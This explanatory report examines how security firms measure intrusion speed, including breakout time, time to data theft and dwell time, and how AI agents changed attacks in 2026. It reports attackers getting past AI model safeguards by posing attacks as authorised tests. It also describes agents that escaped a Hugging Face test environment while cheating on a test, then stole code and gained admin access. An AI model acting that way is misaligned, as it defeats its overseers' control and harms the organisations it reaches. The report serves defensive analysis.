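Sophos described this as 70% faster than the year before. The earlier median was a little over 11 hours if Sophos meant that the time fell by 70%, or just under six if it meant that speed rose by 70%, as in CrowdStrike's usage. Either would be a large change, and a few extreme cases can't move a median much, so the Sophos figure is some of the best independent evidence that attackers became faster inside networks. However, Sophos bought another security firm, Secureworks, in February 2025 and included its cases, so part of the change may reflect different victims.

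The 3.4 hours doesn't conflict with CrowdStrike's 29 minutes, because intruders rarely start on the servers that run Active Directory and may reach several ordinary computers before trying one. Some groups are much quicker. Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2025* (2025) described an intrusion in which the group that CrowdStrike calls SCATTERED SPIDER deceived a service provider's help desk and took over an account with high-level rights across the network within 40 minutes.

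### Handing access to another group

Mandiant's 22-second figure is easy to confuse with CrowdStrike's 27-second record, which is the year's fastest move to a second machine. Mandiant's figure is the median time between one criminal group breaking into a network and a second group getting access to it, which can happen before anyone has moved to another machine.

The measured time ends when the second group has access, even if it doesn't use that access for days. Mandiant linked the fall since 2022 to groups working directly with partners instead of selling access on underground markets. The median is now about 1,300 times shorter, but this mostly reflects a change in how criminals do business with one another rather than in how fast they work.

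This comparison also covers a longer period than the others. According to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the median had fallen steadily since 2023, so comparing the whole drop with CrowdStrike's one-year change is misleading.

Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reported that attackers got in through an earlier compromise in 30% of ransomware attacks, up from 15% in 2024, compared with 10% of all intrusions. When one group hands access to another, security teams tend to give the first group's activity low priority because it looks like a routine malware infection. Mandiant advises treating such alerts as urgent, since a more dangerous group may already have access.

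### Stealing data

Unit 42 measures the time from initial compromise to confirmed data theft. According to the web version of its report, Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026), the fastest 25% of intrusions reached that point within 72 minutes in 2025, compared with 285 minutes in 2024. The company gives both figures for calendar years, although its stated sample ends in September 2025.

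In the blog post announcing the results, *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), Palo Alto Networks called attacks "4x faster" and gave 72 minutes as the time for "the fastest cases". However, 72 minutes is the slowest time within the fastest quarter of incidents, and 22% of incidents took less than an hour.

The fourfold change also comes from a small part of the caseload. In 2024, attackers stole data within an hour in 19% of incidents, so the share within 72 minutes was at least 19%. In 2025 that share was 25%, a rise of at most six percentage points. This small rise was enough to move the cut-off for the fastest quarter from 285 minutes to 72 because few thefts in 2024 took between one hour and 285 minutes.

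More intruders now steal data very quickly, but the median time to theft was about two days in both years. Readers who take "4x faster" as a description of attacks in general would therefore overestimate the change. Companies that prepare only for the median, however, would be far too slow for the quickest quarter of attacks.

The median may be slow to fall partly because some attackers wait on purpose. In Sophos's data, 79% of data thefts and 88% of ransomware deployments happened outside business hours. If business hours are 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. from Monday to Friday, the other hours make up 70% of the week, so attackers do prefer them, but less strongly than the percentages suggest. An intruder who is ready on Wednesday morning may hold off until night, and better tools would not shorten that wait.

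ReliaQuest's fastest theft took six minutes in 2025, compared with 4 hours and 29 minutes in 2024. This is the weakest comparison of the three, because each figure describes one intrusion. The 2024 figure is also surprisingly long, given that nearly a fifth of Unit 42's cases that year took less than an hour. At that rate, the chance that none of 20 thefts took less than an hour would be about 1.5%. ReliaQuest may have timed very few thefts in 2024, or its customers may have faced slower thieves. Either explanation would make the drop to six minutes less remarkable.

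Confusing breakout with theft makes CrowdStrike's and Unit 42's results seem to conflict. In *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy*, Palmer (2026) described CrowdStrike's 29 minutes as the time from an intruder's entry until they leave, having stolen or destroyed data. If that were right, CrowdStrike's average attacker would finish a theft in less than half the cutoff time for Unit 42's fastest quarter. The 29 minutes measures breakout, so the two results are compatible.

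### Discovering the intruder

Mandiant's median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, although other firms reported faster attacks. Mandiant attributed the increase largely to espionage and to North Koreans who obtain remote jobs under false identities. Each kind of case had a median of 122 days. Espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the attacker groups Mandiant observed, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. The longer median is therefore compatible with criminals working faster. It also does not show that defenders became less alert, since victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43%.

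Dwell time is a poor measure of attackers' speed because it also depends on how quickly defenders detect them. In 44% of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated, the attackers informed the victim. A ransom note ends the dwell time, so faster attackers shorten it even if defenders don't improve. Sophos attributed its three-day median to both faster attackers and faster detection.

Sophos's time between an attempt on Active Directory and the detection of the attack also rose, by 16%. Attackers reaching Active Directory earlier could explain most of that increase. Suppose they went after it 11.3 hours into the intrusion one year and 3.4 hours into it the next, and defenders detected them 72 hours into the intrusion both times. The interval would grow from about 61 hours to 69, or by 13%. A longer interval is still bad for the victim, because the attacker has more time to use whatever the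 login server provides.

### Microsoft and Sophos on AI

Microsoft makes the strongest claim about AI and speed. According to Coker, it found that AI had enabled attackers to find passwords, move between machines and steal data in minutes instead of days. Coker's article doesn't give the number of intrusions or an average, or say which events mark the start and end of the timing, so it is unclear whether "minutes" describes most attackers or only the quickest.

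"Days" is also a strange starting point for lateral movement. CrowdStrike and ReliaQuest both put the average breakout time at 48 minutes in 2024, and CrowdStrike's average for criminals was under two hours in every year from 2021 on. "Days" does match Unit 42's median for data theft, but that median was still two days in 2025. Microsoft may have meant the whole sequence of steps after a break-in, or the most capable attackers, whose campaigns it said needed little human intervention.

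Coker's article gives firmer numbers for how attackers got in. Phishing rose from 7% of incidents in 2025 to 23% in 2026, and attacks on internet-facing software rose from 15% to 24%. AI may have contributed to both increases by writing more convincing messages and finding more flaws. But these figures cover only the break-in, so they don't show that attackers moved faster afterwards.

Sophos concluded that AI had not fundamentally changed practical defence. Its investigators confirmed only one use of generative AI by an attacker in the year's caseload, a deepfake video that the recipient reported before it led to an intrusion. Attackers in the 661 cases mostly used the same tools and methods as in earlier years. Compromised identities, including stolen and guessed passwords, were the root cause of 67% of the cases. In 59%, the victim had no multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity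 besides the password) or had set it up incompletely.

The single confirmed case is weak evidence of how often attackers used AI. Sophos wrote that it is nearly impossible to prove that AI produced a phishing email. The unchanged tools are better evidence, although AI could help someone use old tools more quickly. Sophos accepted that AI adds speed and volume to attacks, but claimed that defenders need the same protections whether they face a person or a machine.

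Sophos also found that use of Impacket, a free toolkit that attackers use to extract passwords and control other Windows machines, rose by 83% in the year that attempts on Active Directory came much sooner. Wider use of Impacket, which is much older than ChatGPT, could plausibly have saved attackers time without AI. But Sophos didn't connect the rise to the earlier attempts, and both may have followed from a change in which groups were active.

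Sophos and Microsoft were partly describing different periods. Sophos's cases end in October 2025. Microsoft's report came out almost a year later and cited JadePuffer, a July 2026 campaign, as a sign of the move to fully autonomous AI attacks. AI may have had little effect on most intrusions in Sophos's data but a much larger effect by the following summer. Sophos allowed for this, naming automation and the coordination of attacks as obvious next uses of AI.

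The investigators disagree less about what defenders should do. Microsoft recommended multifactor authentication that resists phishing and tighter limits on administrators' accounts, and said about weak login controls that "most of what we exploit there has nothing to do with AI". Sophos gave similar advice. If a stolen password doesn't work, the attacker's speed makes no difference. Where prevention fails, though, speed matters more than Sophos's conclusion suggests. A security team that needs an hour to investigate an alert can keep up with an attack that takes days, but not with one that takes minutes. Microsoft's call for AI-based defences addresses that problem.

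The other firms fall between these positions. Mandiant wrote that AI made attackers more productive, especially in early work such as researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware, but it did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". This standard is demanding, because AI can speed up a breach that would have happened anyway.

Palo Alto Networks put the 72-minute figure under the heading "AI Is Compressing the Attack Timeline". Unit 42's evidence that AI is speeding up attacks is mostly indirect. In one ransomware case, it recovered scripts whose unusually thorough comments and repeated templates suggested that AI had helped write them. The scripts helped the attackers spread across hundreds of systems, so AI may well have saved them time. But Unit 42 acknowledged that investigators can't observe much of attackers' AI use because it happens on the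 attackers' own computers, and it described attackers as still early in adopting AI.

Unit 42 also cited an experiment from its 2025 report, in which its researchers simulated a ransomware attack using generative AI at every stage and reached data theft in 25 minutes. It called this about 100 times faster than the two-day median in real cases. The experiment shows that such an attack can be quick, but the comparison doesn't measure how much AI sped it up. Researchers running a test have no reason to wait for nightfall or to leave one victim alone while they deal with another, and 19% of the real thefts in 2024 took less than an hour. To measure the effect of AI, Unit 42 would have had to time the same simulated attack without it.

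## Summer and autumn 2026: AI agents and the search for another measure

On 1 September 2026, George Kurtz told Fal.Con, CrowdStrike's annual conference, that "breakout time is over". He argued that AI agents now attack too fast for the measure to mean much. CrowdStrike and other firms published evidence that year of agents carrying out most of an intrusion, but the timings they released were for intervals other than breakout time. In November, *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) still gave the 29-minute average and 27-second record as the latest breakout figures.

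### The August report

CrowdStrike released its 2026 Threat Hunting Report on 3 August. Neither the press release nor the blog post announcing it gives a new breakout time, although the summer reports of 2021, 2022 and 2023 all had one.

The closest thing to a speed record in the announcement is a theft by the criminal group SNARKY SPIDER, which went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The group deceives employees by telephone and targets single sign-on accounts, which open many online applications with one login. Like the figure for the 2025 law-firm theft, this is a time to theft, and the group may never have needed a second machine.

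In the press release, CrowdStrike (2026) also wrote that leads triggered by AI agents grew 2.5 times as fast as leads triggered by humans. A lead is activity that OverWatch's analysts may need to investigate. In the blog post, CrowdStrike (2026) wrote instead that agents produce 2.5 times as many leads as manual activity does. Under the press release's wording, if human-triggered leads rose by 20%, agent-triggered leads rose by 50% but could still be a small minority. Under the blog post's wording, agents account for about 71% of the two kinds combined.

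Neither version counts attacks. The blog post links the growth to customers' own adoption of AI, which it says makes malicious activity harder to distinguish from expected behaviour. A programmer's AI assistant that searches a computer for files and settings could trigger a lead even when no intruder is present.

Other figures cover the period before an intrusion. In the first half of 2026, CrowdStrike observed attackers exploiting flaws for which attack code was public, and 88% of this exploitation took place within 48 hours of the code's release. *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) later reported a share of 91% and a fastest case of 35 minutes. The 35 minutes can't be compared with the 29-minute average breakout time, because it ends when the attacker breaks in, which is when breakout time starts. CrowdStrike also said this exploitation trend predated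 the most advanced AI models.

### Adam Meyers's figures in September

At Fal.Con, Adam Meyers told theCUBE, SiliconANGLE's video studio, that CrowdStrike had tracked about 26 adversaries using AI agents in the previous 30 days, more than in the whole year before that. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports the figure without a second source. TheCUBE was a paid media partner of the event, though SiliconANGLE states that sponsors have no editorial control.

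CrowdStrike tracks more than 290 named groups, so 26 would be about 9% of the total if all 26 are named. In February the company wrote that attackers had not adopted agents at scale. The change over half a year is probably real, but analysts also find more agents once they know what traces to look for.

In Meyers's most striking example, an agent used by the Chinese group VAULT PANDA issued 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, or about one every three seconds. He told Columbus that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour and agents about 1,500. At that rate, an agent would issue 725 commands during an average breakout of 29 minutes, while a person issuing 60 an hour would issue 29. During the record 27-second breakout, the agent would issue about 11 and the person less than one.

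The 58-minute figure is not a breakout time. Meyers said CrowdStrike watched the agent learn as it went, so some of the 1,100 commands may have been failed attempts. VAULT PANDA's intrusions would not count toward the eCrime average, but REVENANT SPIDER's could, since Meyers described that group as using an agent in a ransomware operation.

A second example from the conference suggests that the number of commands an agent runs is a poor measure of its progress. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, said an agent had completed a full attack on one of the company's honeypots (decoy systems that attract intruders) in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. According to Columbus, the decoy recorded 94 events. If each event was one command, this agent ran commands at less than half the rate of VAULT PANDA's agent but finished in under a quarter of the time. A decoy may be much easier to attack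 than a company's network, because its owner wants the intruder to continue.

### Four attackers who left their records open

CrowdStrike's report of 21 October describes four attackers, active between May and August, who used AI agents to make decisions and execute commands. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of a WIRED article, identifies them by the languages they worked in: Russian, Indonesian, Chinese, and a mix of Spanish and English. All four used Claude Code. They bypassed the models' safeguards, often by presenting the attacks as authorised security tests.

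CrowdStrike could study the attackers because each had left software and records in web folders that anyone could open. The researchers could therefore see which models the attackers used and how they divided the work, which investigators normally can't see from inside a victim's network.

The group working in Spanish and English compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations and took credentials and medical records from at least one. It used one agent, the "Supervisor", to choose the next task and another, the "Executor", to carry it out. In one network, security controls blocked the agents' first attempt. Columbus reported that 29 seconds later the agents switched to another route, aiming at the domain controller, the central login server. Seventeen minutes later, they had extracted five password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords) from that server.

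Those 29 seconds measure recovery from a setback, whereas the 29-minute average measures breakout time. Human attackers can recover just as quickly. In 2025, CHATTY SPIDER took ten seconds to change methods after a firewall blocked it. The 17 minutes is more impressive, since SCATTERED SPIDER had taken up to three hours to obtain a victim's central credentials. But the SCATTERED SPIDER timing starts at the first login and covers the whole database, while the Argentine timing starts partway through an intrusion and ends with five hashes.

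People still made important decisions. The Chinese-speaking group let its agents attack only after a human had chosen a course of action, and Meyers said humans did some of the initial probing in these campaigns. He also said the attackers used no new exploits and mostly relied on older models. Their advantage was that they could try many known weaknesses quickly.

Two of the groups used elaborate harnesses, the software that connects a model to tools and keeps it working on a task. The other two used simple ones and still broke into many organisations. CrowdStrike concluded that the main barrier to larger campaigns was the budget for tokens, the units of text that AI providers charge for (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). If so, cheaper models would allow more attacks even if attackers' skills stayed the same.

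### One operator and more than 200 targets

A campaign that CrowdStrike described on 29 October better illustrates scale. A Chinese group it calls VAPOR PANDA used ARTEX, a freely available system in which several agents share the work of a penetration test. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the group combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. Three weeks earlier, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) had reported that an unknown attacker used ARTEX to steal data from financial institutions.

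VAPOR PANDA targeted more than 200 organisations. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike traced attacks in at least 14 countries over 11 days to a single controller, the server that directs the agents. The company said the group gained deep access to the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and probably compromised a third. Most of the 200 organisations were only targeted, so the number doesn't show how many networks the group entered.

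In *ARTEX at Scale*, Trent (2026) emphasised that a human operator directed the whole hierarchy of agents. The agents shared what they had learned, changed paths when blocked and avoided machines with security software. In one intrusion, they used about 1.4 billion input tokens for planning alone. Such an operation can be expensive even when the attacker pays no staff to type commands.

### The ten-hour intrusion

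In *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, Unit 42 describes a ransomware attack it investigated, in which AI agents did most of the work in less than ten hours. The attacker entered through a publicly reachable API. Agents then mapped the internal services, found passwords in stored code and used them to obtain administrators' credentials. The attacker also took keys to the victim's cloud services and used the victim's own AI models for later steps. At the end, an agent wrote an 80-page report on the victim's security weaknesses.

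Unit 42 estimated that human operators would have needed around two weeks for an attack on this scale. Two weeks is 336 hours, about 34 times as long as the attack took, but someone with a 40-hour week would work only 80 of those hours. The comparison is an informed estimate, because the firm did not time a human team on the same network.

Part of the evidence comes from the attacker, who told Unit 42 during ransom negotiations that the operation used advanced AI models and agent software built for attacks. An extortionist has reason to exaggerate, but Unit 42 found supporting evidence, including simultaneous requests to several models and structured files used to pass information between agents. The human still set the objectives and made the consequential decisions.

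This attacker did much more than copy files, so comparing the ten hours with the 72 minutes in which the fastest quarter of Unit 42's 2025 cases reached data theft isn't very meaningful. The agents set up several independent ways back into the network, and the victim would have had to close all of them. A breakout time would not have captured most of what made this intrusion dangerous.

### How common agent-run attacks are

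The security company Rapid7 reported in October that human operators still drove most of the attacks it tracked and that attackers were adopting agents more slowly than the technology allowed. This puts the individual cases in context, though "most" could mean anywhere from 51% to 99% of attacks.

| Evidence | What it covers | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's October report | Four attackers, May to August 2026 | They left their records open on the web |
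| VAPOR PANDA | One group; attacks from one controller over 11 days | The controller intermittently exposed its files |
| VAULT PANDA | 58 minutes of one agent's activity | Meyers chose the example for an interview |
| Amazon's honeypot | One attack on a decoy | Moses chose the example for a conference talk |
| Unit 42's investigation | One ransomware attack | Unit 42 responded to the incident |
| Rapid7's finding | Attacks that Rapid7 tracked | The company's own monitoring and research |

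Attackers who leave their records on an open server may be less careful than others, and better-organised groups could be using agents undetected. Other research has the same limitation. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that Cisco's Talos group studied AI records that hackers had exposed by accident. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) said that its published cases were the most notable and novel, not typical misuse.

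*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) described further campaigns that Unit 42 had tracked, in which agents used standard tools and left distinctive traces. Investigators can recognise those traces, but an agent that left none would look like a fast human or an ordinary script.

Rapid7's finding is compatible with rapid growth in agent-run intrusions. Columbus reported that, less than four months into the second half of 2026, CrowdStrike's hunters had already recorded three times as many as in the entire first half, or nearly five times as many a day. If agents had run 2% of all intrusions in the first half, they would then have run about 10% in the second. CrowdStrike's threefold increase comes without the underlying counts, so the true share could be much lower or higher.

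The two companies may also classify the same attack differently. VAPOR PANDA's campaign had a human operator and a hierarchy of agents, so one analyst could reasonably call it human-driven and another agent-run.

### Why CrowdStrike wants to move on

At Fal.Con in September, Kurtz said he had been wrong to call the 27-second breakout machine speed. "This was human speed with better tools," he said. This weakens his earlier case for AI's role in the 2025 figures, because he had cited the 27 seconds when CRN asked him how much AI was accelerating attacks. "Better tools" could include AI-written scripts, but he no longer presented the record as evidence of AI agents.

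*CrowdStrike's Fal.Con 2026* (Smith, 2026), a blog post from the conference, described the incident with which Kurtz opened his speech. In July, about 1,200 agents escaped from a test environment at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took more than 17,000 actions without a person at the keyboard. They stole source code and gained administrator access to internal systems. The agents had been trying to cheat on a test, and Kurtz said that their intent, rather than the company's defences, had saved the company.

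At the same event, CrowdStrike launched Falcon Guardian, a software product that monitors AI agents on a company's computers and restricts what they can do. The claim that human analysts have no time left to intervene supports the case for buying it, much as short breakout times supported the case for buying Falcon.

CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, went further than Kurtz and told the conference there was "no gap left to measure". That isn't literally true of the published cases, which had measurable intervals, though these may be too short for many security teams. The agents in Argentina needed 17 minutes to get the hashes after changing route, and the attacker in Unit 42's case was active for most of a working day.

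Meyers was more tentative. He told Columbus that CrowdStrike was still debating internally what should replace breakout time, so its executives had declared the measure finished before the company had chosen a replacement.

### What one interval misses

The better argument for a new measure is that breakout time is less informative when an operator runs many agents. A human intruder usually concentrates on a few networks, so the time taken to reach a second machine gives some indication of that intruder's capacity. An operator with many agents can tolerate slower progress in each network.

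For example, a criminal who works alone and takes 29 minutes to break out can do so in about six networks in three hours. An operator with 20 agents, each taking three hours to break out in a separate network, would break out in 20 networks in the same period. The operator's average breakout time would be about six times as long, but the operator would have reached more than three times as many victims.

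Within a single network, breakout time is likewise the same whether the intruder takes a week or ten minutes to reach the next 50 machines. Several agents sharing passwords could make the faster spread much more likely, so a defender who misses the first move may have far less time to limit the damage than the breakout time suggests.

Some attacks never involve a second machine, so breakout time can't measure them. On the page for a briefing about the August report, CrowdStrike noted that one compromised identity often gives attackers access to cloud services without lateral movement. The report also describes attackers who abused an organisation's access to AI models and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. The damage was the bill and the disruption, and the attackers could cause both with a single stolen login. Breakout time had this limitation before AI agents, as the law-firm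 theft showed, but the limitation becomes more serious as companies put more of their data and computing into services that employees reach through one account.

CrowdStrike may also miss the start of more intrusions if agents deliberately avoid computers with security software, as VAPOR PANDA's did.

### Six possible replacements

Columbus listed six measures that could replace breakout time, two describing attackers and four describing defenders. The definitions below of mean time to defense and damage-to-discovery are inferred from their names.

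| Measure | What it would time | Who uses or suggests it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command throughput | Commands an attacker issues in a given period | Meyers, CrowdStrike | About 1,500 an hour for agents |
| Access-broker handoff time | From one group's break-in to a second group's access | Mandiant | Median of 22 s in 2025 |
| Stage clocks | Each step of the defenders' response | Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure | 19 min to detect an attack |
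| Mean time to defense | Average time until defenders stop or block an attack | Columbus's list | – |
| Damage-to-discovery | From the first harm to its discovery | Columbus's list | – |
| Agent revocation time | How long a company takes to shut down its own AI agents | VentureBeat Intelligence | – |

Command throughput would show whether an attacker works faster than any person could. It would not show how long defenders have to respond, because an agent can issue a thousand useless commands or finish an attack with fewer than a hundred. It might be better for detecting agents than for measuring danger.

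Access-broker handoff time applies only when one group passes access to another, so it can't be measured when an agent carries out the whole attack for a single attacker.

**Stage clocks** are the most useful of the six for an organisation that wants to improve. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer group that helps owners of computer systems fix security flaws, published its times after an attack on 21 September. The attackers used two previously unknown flaws to take full control of its ticketing system, and the institute says AI agents ran the rest of the attack. The institute took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount its first response and another nine hours to contain it.

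Detection took 19 minutes, about 1% of those roughly 28 hours, so the institute had much more to gain from assembling its team faster. Its volunteers had to meet in person, and a company with a permanent security team should be quicker. But a single total would not have shown where the delay was. Stage clocks don't measure how fast the attacker moved, however, so they need something to be compared with.

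**Damage-to-discovery** would be closer to what a victim cares about than dwell time is, because it would exclude time before the intruder does any harm. It would also require someone to decide when harm begins. In the law-firm theft, that could be when the caller gained control of the computer or when the first file left it. If defenders stopped an intrusion before any damage, there would be no time to record, so the average would omit those successes, as average breakout time does.

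**Agent revocation time** concerns an organisation's own agents, which an attacker may hijack or which may misbehave on their own. VentureBeat Intelligence, the research arm of the site that published Columbus's article, suggested the measure based on an October survey. It would have helped in a case like Unit 42's, where the intruder used the victim's AI services, but would do little against agents on the attacker's own servers, which the victim can't switch off.

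### The case for keeping breakout time

Breakout time is still useful to defenders because an intruder who needs access to other systems is easier to stop before getting it, whether a person or an agent is issuing the commands. The agents in Argentina went after the domain controller, and those in Unit 42's case moved from one internal service to another. If people still drive most attacks, as Rapid7 found, the measure also remains relevant to the majority.

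Breakout time also remains meaningful when it is very short. If the average fell to ten seconds, defenders would learn that they need automatic containment because no human procedure can respond in time. Sentonas's objection would apply only if intruders reached the second machine at the same moment as the first.

The strongest reason to keep reporting breakout time is that it can be compared across years. CrowdStrike has published average eCrime breakout times for every year from 2021 to 2025, and 2026 is the first year it has reported many agent-run intrusions. Dropping the measure now would remove the most direct way to check whether agents made breakouts faster.

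A single average would not be enough for that check, because a small share of very fast agent-run breakouts would hardly change it. CrowdStrike could publish separate medians for intrusions with and without agents, and the share of breakouts that took less than one minute and less than ten. It could also count intrusions that caused damage without the attacker moving to a second machine. These additions would answer most of the objections to breakout time while allowing CrowdStrike to continue the series.

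### What remains of the 1-10-60 rule

Meyers told Columbus that CrowdStrike had used breakout time to set its own targets and had concluded that "1-10-60 is kind of dead". The rule dates from 2018, when breakout took nearly two hours on average, which left enough time to detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten and contain it in sixty.

With an average of 29 minutes, a team that uses the full eleven minutes for detection and investigation has 18 left for containment, less than a third of the 60 the rule allows. If it then uses all 60, it finishes 42 minutes after the average intruder has reached a second machine. In the 27-second case, the intruder would have reached the second machine 33 seconds before the detection deadline.

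Keeping the rule's proportions but shortening the total to fit the new figures gives these targets:

| Step | 1-10-60 rule | To finish in 29 min | To finish in 27 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 1 min | 25 s | 0.4 s |
| Investigate | 10 min | 4 min 5 s | 3.8 s |
| Contain | 60 min | 24 min 30 s | 22.8 s |
| Total | 71 min | 29 min | 27 s |

A well-staffed team with good software might meet the times in the middle column, though not in every case. It would still be too late for every intruder faster than the mean, and those may well be the majority. In the last column, a person has less than four seconds to decide whether an alert is real.

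The first two targets are still somewhat useful after a breakout or when the attacker needs more time to do harm. If the blocked attempt in Argentina had set off an alert, a team that met both targets would have had about six minutes to isolate the domain controller before the agents extracted the hashes. But SNARKY SPIDER's theft would have begun before the same team finished investigating.

### What automatic containment can and cannot do

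Software can disconnect a computer, disable an account or end a login session within seconds of a detection, without waiting for a person. A 27-second breakout leaves no time for that wait, and even the four-minute containment that ReliaQuest reported for customers using AI and automation would be too slow to stop it.

The software has to cut off all of the intruder's access. Disconnecting an employee's laptop would not have stopped SNARKY SPIDER if the group was logged in to the company's online applications from one of the group's own computers. Unit 42 recommends revoking passwords, ending sessions, freezing the systems that build and release software, and isolating cloud accounts, all at the same time. If defenders close off access one route at a time, agents can use the remaining routes to create more.

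Automatic containment depends on detection, however. It can't isolate an unmonitored machine, and it may not react to an intruder who behaves like the employee whose password they stole. It also can't recover stolen data, so an attacker who takes something valuable in the first few seconds will succeed even if the response starts promptly.

Mistakes are another limit, and companies' own AI agents make them more likely. If a company has 10,000 suspicious events a day and ten come from intruders, software that correctly stops 99% of the intruders' events and wrongly stops 1% of the rest would block about ten real threats and 100 legitimate activities. Cutting off a receptionist's laptop by mistake is a nuisance, but cutting off a hospital's records server could endanger patients. Companies can reasonably let software act without approval to end a session or isolate an ordinary computer, and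 require a person's approval before it shuts down a critical system, though this slows the response where the damage could be greatest.

Controls that prevent a step work without defenders having to react faster than the attacker. In Unit 42's case, the attacker tried to plant hidden access in the files that define the victim's cloud systems, but rules restricting changes to those files stopped the attempt. The controls in Argentina also blocked the agents' first attempt, but the agents found another open route to the domain controller in 29 seconds.
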